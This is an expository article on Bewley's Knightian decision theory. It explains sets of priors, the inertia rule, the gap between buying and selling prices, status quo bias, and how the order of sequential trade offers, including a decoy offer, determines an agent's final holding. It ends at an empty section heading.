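# Order-dependent outcomes when an agent trades away from a moving status quo

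## The agent, its set of probabilities and its rule for accepting trades

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a firm, should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The standard model gives the agent a single probability for each event. In 1986 the Yale economist Truman Bewley described an agent that instead uses a set of probabilities and gives up what it has only for something better under every one of them. This agent may refuse both to buy and to sell a bet at the same price. If it trades several times and compares each offer with what it holds at that point, the order of the offers can determine what it ends up owning.

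### One prior and expected utility

Tomorrow will be either rainy or dry. These are the two *states of the world*. A *holding* is what the agent owns at a given moment, written as (dollars paid if rainy, dollars paid if dry). For example, (20, 0) is a ticket that pays 20 dollars if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, while (10, 10) pays 10 dollars whatever the weather.

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). It needs a utility function, which puts a number on each consequence, and a probability function, which puts a number between 0 and 1 on each state. One such assignment of probabilities to the states is a *prior*. The agent multiplies the utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. Suppose that money matters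 linearly: each extra dollar adds as much utility as the one before, so dollars can stand in for utility. If p is the probability of rain, the expected value of a holding (a, b) is then

E_p(a, b) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

At p = 0.5, the ticket (20, 0) and the sure payoff (10, 10) are both worth 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. At p = 0.55, the ticket is worth 11, so the agent prefers it.

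An agent with one prior can rank any two holdings because it gives each a single number, and any two numbers can be compared. Economists state this ability as the *completeness* axiom: for any two options f and g, the agent finds f at least as good as g, or g at least as good as f, or both, in which case it is indifferent. A second axiom is *transitivity*: if the agent finds f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, it also finds f at least as good as h. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) point out in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* that most economic analyses assume both axioms.

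### What Bewley dropped, and why

Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and some further axioms chooses as if it had one prior and maximised expected utility. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley removed completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's version of the theory. The paper circulated as a Yale discussion paper and appeared in a journal only in 2002.

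Bewley wanted to formalize the distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, and *uncertainty*, where they are not. Car accidents are common enough for insurers to estimate their frequency well. *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2010) gives the example of a particular B-rated firm going bankrupt next year, for which nobody has a comparable record. The distinction mattered to Knight because he traced profit to entrepreneurs who invest without knowing the odds. A single prior cannot represent it, because an agent that assigns probability 0.5 to heads on a coin it has tossed a thousand times, and 0.5 to rain in a city it has never visited, will bet the same way on both.

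Single priors also make betting look too attractive. If one person puts the probability of rain at 0.45 and another puts it at 0.55, the second can buy the ticket (20, 0) from the first for 10 dollars, and each expects to gain a dollar. People often disagree about probabilities, yet they seldom bet on them. The National Science Foundation (1988) presented this as a paradox for the standard view when it described a grant to Yale for a Knightian theory of choice. The project was also meant to explain missing insurance markets and business routines such as keeping advertising at a constant proportion of sales.

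### The unanimity ranking

Bewley's agent has a *set of priors* instead of a single prior. The set contains all the probability assignments the agent takes seriously, with no weights among them. The weights must be absent because an agent that gave equal weight to 0.4 and 0.6 could average them to 0.5 and would again have a single prior. In the weather example, the set contains every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6. Bewley argued in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* that the confidence regions of classical statistics can supply such a range.

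The agent compares two options one prior at a time. With u for the utility function and P for the set of priors, the ranking is:

f is better than g if and only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.

A holding that passes this test is *unanimously better*. Two holdings are *incomparable* when some priors favour one and some the other. If P has a single member, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, as Rigotti and Shannon (2005) note in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*. Each added prior is another test to pass, so an agent with a larger set ranks fewer pairs. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, therefore treat the size of the set as a measure of both how much uncertainty the agent perceives and how incomplete its preferences are.

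The range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains infinitely many priors, but the agent needs to check only the two ends. Let D(p) be the expected value of f minus the expected value of g. Both are straight lines in p, so D is a straight line too. Any p in the range is a weighted average of the ends, p = (1 − t) × 0.4 + t × 0.6 with t between 0 and 1, and therefore

D(p) = (1 − t) × D(0.4) + t × D(0.6).

If D is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. If it is zero or negative at either end, f is not strictly better under that prior, and so is not unanimously better. Checking only the ends works for any utility function, including one that is not linear in money, because expected utility is linear in the probability.

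Here are three holdings set against a sure ten dollars:

| Holding | Expected value at 0.4 | Expected value at 0.6 | Compared with (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 5) | 11 | 14 | unanimously better |
| (20, 0) | 8 | 12 | incomparable |
| (4, 12) | 8.80 | 7.20 | unanimously worse |

The agent prefers (20, 5) to (10, 10) even though it pays only half as much in dry weather. Unanimity among priors is therefore a weaker requirement than a higher payment in every state. The two requirements would be equivalent only if the agent's set contained every probability from 0 to 1.

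The ranking is transitive. If f beats g and g beats h under every prior, then at each p the expected value of f exceeds that of g, which exceeds that of h, so f beats h under every prior too. The ranking is incomplete because neither of a pair like (20, 0) and (10, 10) beats the other under every prior. All of this incompleteness comes from the agent's beliefs. The agent can always rank amounts of money that do not depend on the weather. For example, it prefers (11, 11) to (10, 10) under any prior.

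Nakamura and Yanagita contrast Bewley's model, which requires all priors to agree and so can leave some pairs unranked, with a model by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, in which f counts as at least as good as g if any one prior supports it. Lehrer and Teper's ranking is complete but not transitive. For example, it ranks (10, 10) as at least as good as (20, 0), because the prior 0.4 supports this, and (20, 0) as at least as good as (11, 11), because the prior 0.6 supports that. But it does not rank (10, 10) as at least as good as (11, 11), because no prior supports that comparison.

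### Incomparable is different from indifferent

Incomparable holdings differ from tied ones because a small bonus breaks a tie but can leave incomparable holdings incomparable. An agent with the single prior 0.5 is indifferent between (20, 0) and (10, 10), so adding one cent to the ticket in both states makes the agent prefer the ticket. Bewley's agent still cannot compare the ticket with the sure ten dollars after a bonus of a whole dollar, because the ticket is then (21, 1), worth 9 at one end of the range and 13 at the other. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, makes the general point that improving one of two incomparable options need not make it the better one.

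A large enough bonus does make the ticket better than (10, 10), but it has to exceed two dollars. With a bonus of exactly two dollars, the ticket is (22, 2), which is worth 10 at a probability of 0.4 and more at every higher probability. Whether that makes it better than (10, 10) depends on the definition. Bewley required a strict inequality under each prior, as Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) explain in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, so on his definition it is not better. Gilboa and colleagues start from "at least as good under every prior", which would put (22, 2) ahead. The formula above follows Bewley.

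True indifference between two holdings means that they have equal expected value under every prior in the agent's set. In the weather example, this never happens with two different holdings. The difference between their expected values is a straight line in p, so if it is zero at both 0.4 and 0.6, it is also zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and the two holdings pay the same in each state.

Ties are also transitive, meaning that if f ties with g and g ties with h, then f ties with h. Incomparability is not, since (10, 10) is incomparable with (20, 0), and (20, 0) is incomparable with (11, 11), but (11, 11) is better than (10, 10).

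### The inertia rule

An incomplete ranking does not determine what the agent should do. Lopomo and colleagues separate two ideas that coincide when preferences are complete. An option is *maximal* if nothing else available is better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as everything else available. In a menu of (10, 10), (20, 0) and (9, 9), the ranking eliminates only (9, 9), which leaves two maximal options and no optimal one, but the agent must still choose. If it accepted every trade between incomparable holdings, it could give up (11, 11) for (20, 0) and then (20, 0) for (10, 10), and finish a dollar poorer whatever the weather, a small instance of what decision theorists call a money pump.

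Bewley therefore added a second assumption, which he called inertia. He assumed that there is a *status quo*, the holding the agent keeps if it declines the current offer, and that the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers the alternative to the status quo. Combined with the unanimity ranking, this gives the *inertia rule*, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something unanimously better. An agent that holds (10, 10) takes (20, 5) and declines (20, 0).

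The rule has to be specified separately from the ranking, because it describes what the agent does when it has no preference. When modelling markets, Dana and Riedel first let agents trade on the ranking alone, and find that an agent may move from its original endowment to a plan it cannot compare with that endowment. They then add inertia to exclude such trades.

Gilboa and colleagues close the gaps differently, by pairing the unanimity ranking with a second, complete ranking that compares options by their lowest expected utility over the set of priors. The second ranking is a *completion*, meaning that it keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills in the missing ones. It places (10, 10) above (20, 0), because their lowest expected utilities are 10 and 8. An agent that follows this worst-case ranking will swap the ticket for the sure money. An agent that follows the inertia rule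 and already owns the ticket will keep it, because the ticket has the higher expected utility under the prior 0.6. Inertia therefore differs from pessimism, since an agent that is cautious in Bewley's sense can keep a risky holding indefinitely.

That dependence on the starting point is the most obvious objection to the rule. Two agents with identical beliefs and tastes, facing the same pair of holdings, will end up with different ones because they started in different places. Bewley still thought the rule rational. According to a review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002) is mainly concerned with making inertia precise and defending its rationality, and it offers three versions of the assumption. Mandler gives a practical defence, arguing that agents who lack a preference would endanger the goals they are sure of by choosing arbitrarily, and that staying put is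 the most obvious protection. Gilboa and colleagues compare the case to criminal law, where the court acquits by default if the evidence does not prove guilt.

The defence is persuasive, but it requires a default. Inertia doesn't help someone who must pick one of two tickets and has no third option. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper from 2000, points out that the rule also doesn't choose among several alternatives that all beat the status quo. When offers arrive one at a time, the agent never faces that choice directly, because it answers each offer before it sees the next.

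### A moving status quo and three kinds of offer

For a single trade, the status quo is whatever the agent starts with. For a series of trades, it could stay fixed at the original holding or it could move. With a *moving status quo*, each accepted trade makes the new holding the status quo for the next offer. Suppose the agent starts with (10, 10) and accepts (12, 12). If someone now offers (11, 11), the agent declines, although it would have accepted that offer when it held (10, 10). It compares only its current holding with the one it would get, ignoring offers it has already turned down and offers that may come later.

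An *open swap offer* lets the agent exchange whatever it holds for a named holding, such as (12, 12). A *conditional swap offer* is available only if the agent has a particular holding, such as an offer to exchange (20, 5) for (22, 6). An *additive offer* adds a bet to the agent's current holding. For example, a bet that pays the agent 3 dollars if it rains and costs it 1 dollar if it stays dry turns (10, 10) into (13, 9) and (20, 5) into (23, 4).

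The agent's utility is linear in money, so an additive bet is worth the same whatever the agent already holds. This bet raises expected value by 0.60 at a probability of 0.4 and by 1.40 at 0.6, so the agent accepts it from any holding. The value of a swap, however, depends on what the agent gives up. An agent who swaps (10, 10) for (12, 12) gains two dollars, while one who swaps (13, 13) for it loses one.

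## One bet: why the agent will neither buy nor sell at the same price

A ticket pays 10 dollars if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 4 dollars at the prior 0.4 and 6 dollars at the prior 0.6. Bewley's agent buys the ticket only for less than 4 dollars and, if it already owns one, sells only for more than 6. At prices from 4 to 6 dollars, it neither buys nor sells.

### Deriving the two prices

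Suppose the agent has cash and no ticket, and someone offers it the ticket for x dollars. Buying changes its payoff by 10 − x dollars in rain and by −x dollars in dry weather. At a probability of rain p, the expected value of that change is

p × (10 − x) + (1 − p) × (−x) = 10p − x.

Under the inertia rule, the agent trades only if the expected change is positive under every prior. For a buyer, the expected change is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 4 − x, so the agent buys only if x is below 4. For an owner who sells, the expected change is x − 10p. This is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals x − 6, so the owner sells only if x is above 6.

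At 5 dollars, buying is worth −1 dollar at the prior 0.4 and +1 at 0.6, while selling is worth +1 and −1. Each trade fails at one end of the range. An agent with the single prior 0.5 values the ticket at exactly 5 dollars and switches there:

| Price | Set of priors, no ticket | Set of priors, owns ticket | Single prior, no ticket | Single prior, owns ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | buys | keeps it | buys | keeps it |
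| $4.50 | declines | keeps it | buys | keeps it |
| $5.50 | declines | keeps it | declines | sells |
| $7.00 | declines | sells | declines | sells |

The agent without a ticket declines to buy at 4.50 dollars because it cannot compare buying with doing nothing. It declines at 7 dollars because buying is worse under every prior. Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, name the two ends of the price range in which the agent cannot compare the options. The *buying price*, here 4 dollars, is the highest price at which the agent prefers the ticket to doing nothing. The *no-buying price*, here 6 dollars, is the lowest price at which it is confident that doing nothing is better.

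The same caution produces both the agent's buying price and its selling price, so an owner who asks for more than 6 dollars need not be bargaining. Selling the rain ticket for 6 dollars leaves the agent 4 dollars worse off in rain and 6 dollars better off in dry weather. Paying 4 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 if it stays dry has the same effect. An agent that won't pay more than 4 dollars for the dry-weather ticket therefore won't accept less than 6 for the rain ticket.

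If the priors run from a to b and the ticket pays z dollars, the buying and selling prices are a × z and b × z, a gap of (b − a) × z. Narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 moves the prices to 4.50 and 5.50 and halves the gap. With one prior, a equals b and there is no gap. If the set contained every probability from 0 to 1, the agent would pay nothing for the ticket and would want more than 10 dollars to sell it.

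Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version that does not need linear utility. The agent's buying price is the lowest of the prices it would pay under each of its priors. Its *short-selling price*, the least it would charge to issue a ticket it does not own, is the highest of the prices it would charge under each prior. When utility is linear, issuing a ticket and selling one have the same effect on the agent's payoffs, so the short-selling price is also the owner's selling price.

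*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) studies a stricter rule, under which the agent moves only if the new option's worst expected utility exceeds the old option's best. For a trade between the ticket and cash, the thresholds are still 4 and 6. The two rules can lead to different choices when both holdings are uncertain. Bewley's agent would trade (20, 0) for (21, 1) because the new holding pays an extra dollar in every state. The stricter agent declines because the new holding is worth 9 at worst and the old one 12 at best.

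### Status quo bias without a change of taste

If one of two identical agents has the ticket and the other has 5 dollars, neither will swap. Economists call a tendency to favour what one already has *status quo bias*. The *endowment effect* occurs when the least an owner would accept for a good exceeds the most the same person would pay for it. Bewley's agent shows both, even though it weighs lost and gained dollars equally and has the same priors and utility function whether or not it owns the ticket. Ownership only determines which holding must be better under every prior for the agent to swap.

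The predominant explanation in behavioural economics is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, set such findings against the usual assumption in economics that people have "stable, well-defined preferences". In a model published the same year, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave up stability. As Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, present it, a person who starts with the bundle x gives another bundle y the utility

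U_x(y) = u_1(y_1 − x_1) + … + u_n(y_n − x_n).

Each term measures the gain or loss of one good. Because the formula includes x, a person can rank the same two bundles differently when what they own changes.

Suppose that gaining the ticket adds 5 units of utility and losing it takes away 10, while gaining a dollar adds 1 and losing a dollar takes away 2. This person will pay at most $2.50 for the ticket, since losing $2.50 takes away 5 units, and will want at least $10 to give it up. This gap between the buying and selling prices can arise without a set of priors. Masatlioglu and Ok show that every version of the Tversky–Kahneman model produces such a gap on every trade.

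### Mandler's case for fixed but incomplete preferences

The alternative is to keep preferences stable and give up completeness. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argues for this on two main grounds. If preferences change with endowments, the theory treats one person with different endowments as several agents, and many properties of their preferences can no longer be tested empirically. We also cannot judge whether a decision makes the person better or worse off. Someone who owns the ticket prefers it to 5 dollars, the same person without it prefers the 5 dollars, and nothing in the theory determines which preference should count.

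A fixed set of priors avoids the first problem because it links one choice to another. If an agent buys the 10-dollar ticket below 4 dollars and sells it above 6, its priors run from 0.4 to 0.6. If the ticket paid 20 dollars in rain instead, the agent should buy it below 8 dollars and sell it above 12, and any other pair of prices would refute the theory. Mandler (2025) goes further in *The Rationality of Choice*, arguing that the gap between buying and selling prices follows from rationality rather than violating it, because staying put protects agents from harm.

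It is too strong to call models untestable when they restrict how preferences shift. Apesteguia and Ballester work out the conditions that choices must satisfy for a "book" of preference relations to explain them. The Tversky–Kahneman model is also testable because it implies a gap between buying and selling prices on every trade. Masatlioglu and Ok cite studies in which experienced traders show no such gap.

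They also find that the model can contradict status quo bias. In their example, gaining a mug adds 1 unit, losing a mug subtracts 2, and gaining x dollars adds x to the power 0.8. Someone who starts with nothing chooses a mug and 100 dollars over 103 dollars and no mug, by 40.81 to 40.76. Once the person owns the mug and the 100 dollars, trading the mug for 3 more dollars is worth −2 + 2.41 = 0.41, so the person reverses the choice. This happens because 3 dollars count for much more as a separate gain than as an addition to a gain of 100 dollars.

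Mandler's own theory is also flexible, because some set of priors will fit almost any gap on a single ticket, so only further bets can test it. Lewandowski and colleagues give a numerical example that shows how little an observer can learn from one ticket. A loss-averse agent considers the priors 0.4 and 0.6 for an event on which a ticket pays 10 dollars. Its buying price is 2.39 and its short-selling price 7.61, a gap of 5.22. Either prior alone would give a gap of 3.56, so having two priors adds only 1.66. But an agent with the single prior 0.5 and two utility functions, neither of which it can rule out, has the same buying, no-buying and short-selling prices, so an observer who sees only the prices can't tell whether the agent is unsure of the odds or of its own tastes.

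*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) found incomplete preferences in 39% of its subjects, and at about the same rate when the odds were objective, which points to imprecise tastes. This matters more for Bewley than for Mandler, whose argument allows for imprecise tastes. In Bewley's model the agent is unsure only of the odds, so a ticket on a fair coin should have no gap between its buying and selling prices. Mandler's second complaint, about welfare, is also weaker than it seems. Fixed preferences do imply that selling the ticket for 7 dollars is a gain, but they too leave open whether selling it for 5 dollars is, because neither the ticket nor the 5 dollars is better.

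The two accounts are compatible. The 2007 paper *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences* combines them in one theory, and Lewandowski and colleagues attribute between 34% and 59% of the gap in a companion experiment to imprecision. Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that fuzzy preferences and a general propensity towards the status quo explain the same findings without loss aversion. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends the bias by arguing that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. That might justify keeping an old building, but it is harder to apply to a betting ticket.

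One way to separate the explanations is to change what happens when the person does nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* suggests announcing that a trade will go ahead unless the owner objects. If people are attached to what they own, they should object. Bewley's agent would let the ticket go for 5 dollars, because its status quo is whatever it gets by doing nothing, which is now the cash.

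### Choosing among several improvements

The inertia rule leaves open which option to take when several beat the status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok developed a theory of that choice in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) and derived it again from simpler axioms in 2013. The theory applies to any finite set of options, including job offers, and does not require probabilities.

The agent scores each option on several criteria. With no status quo, it chooses the option with the highest total. If there is a status quo, it discards every option that scores lower than the status quo on any criterion, then chooses the highest total among those that remain. If no other option remains, it keeps the status quo. The model therefore uses two rankings. The first compares options criterion by criterion. It is incomplete and determines whether the agent may leave the status quo. The second ranks options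 by total, and is a completion of the first because an option that does better on every criterion also has a higher total.

Masatlioglu and Ok show that an agent chooses in this way if and only if it satisfies three conditions. First, its choices must be consistent as long as the status quo stays the same. Second, if it would leave the status quo for another option, that option must be its only choice once it becomes the status quo. Third, if it would leave the status quo for anything else on the menu, the status quo must have no effect on what it chooses.

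In the weather example, the two criteria can be expected value at 0.4 and expected value at 0.6. Their sum is twice the expected value at 0.5, so the completion ranks holdings as an agent with the single prior 0.5 would.

| Holding | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) | 9.00 | 9.00 | 18 |
| (10, 10) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20 |
| (11, 11) | 11.00 | 11.00 | 22 |
| (24, 0) | 9.60 | 14.40 | 24 |

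With no status quo, the agent chooses (24, 0). If it starts with (10, 10), it has to rule out (24, 0), because that holding is worth only 9.60 at the prior 0.4, and it takes (11, 11) instead. If it starts with (9, 9), every other holding is an improvement, and it takes (24, 0). The agent that starts with a dollar less therefore ends up with the better holding, as judged by its own completion.

*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) does not use a completion. Its agent may take any option that beats the status quo and that nothing else on the menu beats. Starting from (9, 9), the agent could take either (11, 11) or (24, 0), since neither beats the other. The theory assumes less about the agent's preferences but does not determine which of the two the agent takes.

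### From status quo bias to a set of priors

Bewley began with an incomplete ranking and added inertia. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, goes in the opposite direction. It starts from an agent with a complete preference for every possible status quo, plus one for choices with no status quo, and imposes five axioms:

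1. *Monotonicity*: the agent leaves the status quo for an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. It treats options that are equally good in every state alike.
2. *Continuity*: if the agent would accept each of a series of options that come ever closer to g, it would also accept g. Similar conditions apply to small changes in the status quo and to choices without one.
3. *Independence*: the agent would leave f for g if and only if it would also leave a lottery between f and some third option h for the lottery that puts g in place of f at the same odds.
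4. *Status quo irrelevance*: the agent ranks two options that both beat the status quo as it would if there were no status quo.
5. *Status quo bias*: if the agent would leave f for g, or finds g at least as good as f when there is no status quo, then it strictly prefers g to f once g is the status quo.

Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies all five if and only if it chooses as follows. It has one utility function, one set of priors and one rule that combines the expected utilities under those priors into a score, which rises when they rise. The agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under every prior and better under at least one. It uses the score to choose among such options, and also when there is no status quo. This test for leaving is slightly weaker than Bewley's, so at a price of exactly 4 dollars, Ortoleva's agent buys the ticket and Bewley's declines.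 If the agent also satisfies ordinary independence when there is no status quo, the score is expected utility under a single prior inside the set, such as 0.5 when the set runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

In the proof, Ortoleva ranks f above g whenever the agent would switch from g to f. The axioms ensure that this ranking meets the conditions of Bewley's theorem, which yields the priors.

The gap between buying and selling prices follows from the fifth axiom and continuity. Suppose that, with no status quo, the agent is indifferent between the ticket and 5 dollars. The fifth axiom implies that it strictly prefers whichever of the two it already owns. Continuity then implies that it also refuses to sell the ticket for slightly more than 5 dollars or to buy it for slightly less. A single prior cannot produce this gap, so the agent's set of priors must contain more than one.

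Ortoleva presents the theorem as a behavioural justification for Bewley's incomplete preferences. The justification is limited because the fifth axiom assumes the bias, so it cannot show that the bias is reasonable. But the theorem narrows the dispute over shifting preferences. Ortoleva starts with a separate preference for every status quo, which Mandler objects to, and the axioms tie all these preferences to one set of priors and one utility function.

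The fourth axiom distinguishes this theory from the Tversky–Kahneman model. Someone whose default dinner is pet food will choose between a French and an Italian restaurant as if that default did not exist. Ortoleva concedes that a default of last night's leftovers might well affect which restaurant looks more attractive, but the axiom rules this out.

Ortoleva also applies the theory to asset prices. In the weather example, suppose an agent can buy the rain ticket, buy a bond that pays 5 dollars whatever the weather, or keep its status quo of buying nothing. Market analysts put the probability of rain at 0.5, as the agent does when it has no status quo, so both assets have an expected payoff of 5 dollars. The agent will buy the bond at 4.90, a return of about 2%. It won't buy the ticket until the price falls to about 4 dollars, which is the ticket's expected payoff at the prior 0.4. At the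 analysts' probability, that price gives an expected return of 25%. An economist who assumed a single prior of 0.5 would conclude that the agent was strongly averse to risk, although its utility is linear in money.

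## Two swaps in two orders: how the first offer decides the final holding

When an agent receives two offers in turn, whatever it holds after the first is its status quo for the second, so its final holding can depend on which offer came first.

Suppose the agent starts with S = (10, 10) and will receive two open swap offers: R = (16, 8), which pays more if it rains, and D = (8, 16), which pays more if it stays dry. At a probability of rain p, R is worth 8 + 8p dollars and D is worth 16 − 8p.

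| Holding | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.45 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = (10, 10) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| R = (16, 8) | 11.20 | 11.60 | 12.00 | 12.80 |
| D = (8, 16) | 12.80 | 12.40 | 12.00 | 11.20 |

R and D are both worth more than $10 under every prior from 0.4 to 0.6, so the agent would trade S for either. Neither is worth more than the other under every prior, because D is worth $1.60 more at 0.4 and R is worth $1.60 more at 0.6.

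If R is offered first, the agent swaps S for R and then declines D, which is worth less than R at the prior 0.6. If D is offered first, the agent swaps S for D and then declines R, which is worth less than D at the prior 0.4. Repeating the second offer makes no difference, because the agent will decline it for the same reason every time. An agent with the single prior 0.45 ends with D in either order. If R is offered first, it takes R and then swaps R for D.

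A small bonus on the second offer doesn't change the outcome either, since D would need to pay over $1.60 more in each state to beat R. A later offer can erase the effect of the order only if it beats both R and D. For example, an agent holding either one will accept (13, 13), which is worth $13 under every prior. An agent with R also accepts (17, 9), which pays a dollar more than R in each state, but an agent with D declines it because at the prior 0.4 the offer is worth $12.20 and D is worth $12.80.

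### Which holdings a reordering can reach

The same reasoning extends to any finite number of open swap offers. Say that one holding *beats* another if it is unanimously better, and call an offer *undominated* if no other offer beats it. Suppose each offer arrives once, in some order, and the agent follows the inertia rule with a moving status quo. Then:

- The final holding is never unanimously worse than anything the agent was able to take.
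- Reordering the offers can produce every undominated offer that beats S, and nothing else. If no offer beats S, the agent keeps S in every order.
- The order matters only if at least two undominated offers beat S.

The proof needs only the inertia rule and two properties of the ranking: it is transitive, and no holding beats itself.

1. *The final holding beats every earlier one.* The agent accepts a swap only if the new holding beats the old one. Its holdings therefore form a chain in which each beats the one before, and by transitivity the last beats all the others. If the agent ends with anything other than S, that holding beats S.

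2. *No offer beats the final holding.* Call the final holding f and suppose some offer x beats it. When x arrived, the agent had some holding h. Either h is f itself or, by step 1, f beats h. Since x beats f, x also beats h, by transitivity in the second case. The agent must therefore have accepted x. But then f either is x or beats x, again by step 1. If f is x, then x beats itself. If f beats x while x beats f, transitivity again implies that x beats itself, which is impossible.

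3. *Every undominated offer that beats S is reachable.* Put that offer first. The agent accepts it because it beats S, and declines everything afterwards because nothing beats it.

4. *Nothing else is reachable.* If no offer beats S, the agent declines them all. If some offer does beat S, step 2 rules out S as the final holding, and steps 1 and 2 together imply that the agent ends with an undominated offer that beats S. If there is only one such offer, every order leads to it. If there are several, each is the outcome of any order that starts with it.

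The result rules out two of the five offers R, D, (12, 12), (11, 11) and (24, 0) as final holdings. The agent never ends with (11, 11), because (12, 12) beats it. It also never ends with (24, 0). No other offer beats (24, 0), but it is worth only $9.60 at the prior 0.4, so it does not beat S. The five offers can arrive in 120 orders. The agent ends with whichever of R, D and (12, 12) comes first, so each is the outcome of 40 orders. An agent with the single prior 0.55 would end with (24, 0) in all 120 orders, because (24, 0) is worth $13.20 at that prior, more than any other offer.

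Without transitivity, an agent can turn down an offer and finish with something worse. Suppose the agent adds a safety limit to its rule, refusing any swap that would change its payoff by more than 5 dollars in either state. It would swap (10, 10) for (14, 14), and (14, 14) for (18, 18), but not (10, 10) for (18, 18). If it starts with (10, 10) and (18, 18) is offered first, it declines, then accepts (14, 14), and ends up with 4 dollars less in either state than if the offers had come in the reverse order. Step 2 of the proof fails here because (18, 18) beats the final holding, (14, 14), but doesn't beat (10, 10), which the agent held when (18, 18) was offered.

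The proof also relies on the offers being open, because an agent may not have the holding a conditional offer requires when that offer arrives.

The reachable holdings are the same ones Gerasimou's agent chooses from when it sees the whole menu at once. When offers arrive in sequence, their order determines which of these holdings the agent gets.

### A decoy that steers the agent

Adding a dominated offer can change how many orders lead to each holding, but not which holdings are reachable. Let Q = (14, 8), which pays $2 less than R in rain and the same in dry weather. Q is worth $10.40 at the prior 0.4 and $11.60 at 0.6, so it beats S but loses to R. Q and D are incomparable, because D is worth more at 0.4 and less at 0.6.

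| Order of offers | What the agent holds | Final holding |
|---|---|---|
| Q, R, D | S, then Q, then R | R |
| Q, D, R | S, then Q, then R | R |
| R, Q, D | S, then R | R |
| R, D, Q | S, then R | R |
| D, Q, R | S, then D | D |
| D, R, Q | S, then D | D |

If only R and D are offered, the agent ends with R in one of the two orders and D in the other. With Q added, it ends with R in four of the six orders. A counterparty who wants the agent to end with R, but has to present D before R, can present Q first. The agent then takes Q, declines D, and trades up to R.

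Consumer choice researchers call a similar pattern the *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when the menu includes a slightly worse version of it. Gerasimou's model explains why the effect is stronger when people can put off choosing. In the sequence of swaps, Q affects the outcome by raising the standard that D has to meet.

Adding the decoy Q also makes it possible to distinguish incomparability from a tie. An agent with the single prior 0.5 values R and D at 12 dollars each. If it swaps only for a strict gain, it too keeps whichever of the two comes first, and it chooses among S, R and D as Bewley's agent does. The two agents differ when the offers come in the order Q, D, R. The single-prior agent values Q at 11 dollars, so it swaps Q for D and keeps D, while Bewley's agent declines D and ends with R.

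Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, shows that an agent can swap among options it is indifferent between without reaching an inferior outcome, while swaps between options it cannot compare can leave it worse off, as when it trades (11, 11) for (20, 0) and then (20, 0) for (10, 10). Mandler finds no behavioural difference between indifference and incompleteness in a single choice.

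### What control of the order is worth

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.4, and a counterparty who knows this has to make both offers. If it offers R first, it hands over a holding worth $11.20 in exchange for S, which is worth $10, and loses $1.20. If it offers D first, it hands over a holding worth $12.80 and loses $2.80. Offering R first therefore saves the counterparty $1.60, and the agent still gains $1.20 compared with keeping S.

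At a true probability p, the difference between the two holdings is

(8 + 8p) − (16 − 8p) = 16p − 8.

The difference is −$1.60 when the chance of rain is 0.4, zero at 0.5 and +$1.60 at 0.6, so which order is cheaper for the counterparty depends on that chance. A counterparty that knew only that the chance was between 0.4 and 0.6 could not tell which offer to make first. To profit from choosing the order, it has to know more about the weather than the agent does. A broker who earns a commission on R doesn't need to know more, because putting R first benefits the broker whatever the chance of rain.

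The stakes shrink as the agent's set of priors narrows. If the set runs from 0.49 to 0.51, the order still determines the outcome, but the difference in value is at most 16 cents as long as the true chance lies in that range. If the set runs from 0.4 to 0.45, D beats R and the order does not matter.

The agent's gain over S is guaranteed only if its set of priors contains the true probability. If the true chance of rain is 0.2, R is worth $9.60, so an agent that leaves S for R loses 40 cents in expected value. D is worth $14.40 at the same probability, so the choice of order changes the expected value of the final holding by $4.80.

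Shops face a version of the counterparty's problem when they arrange products. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) models buyers who go through a list and compare each product with the one they have provisionally chosen. The order of the list affects what these buyers purchase, but it doesn't affect buyers who choose their favourite from the whole list.

### Whether the agent is being exploited

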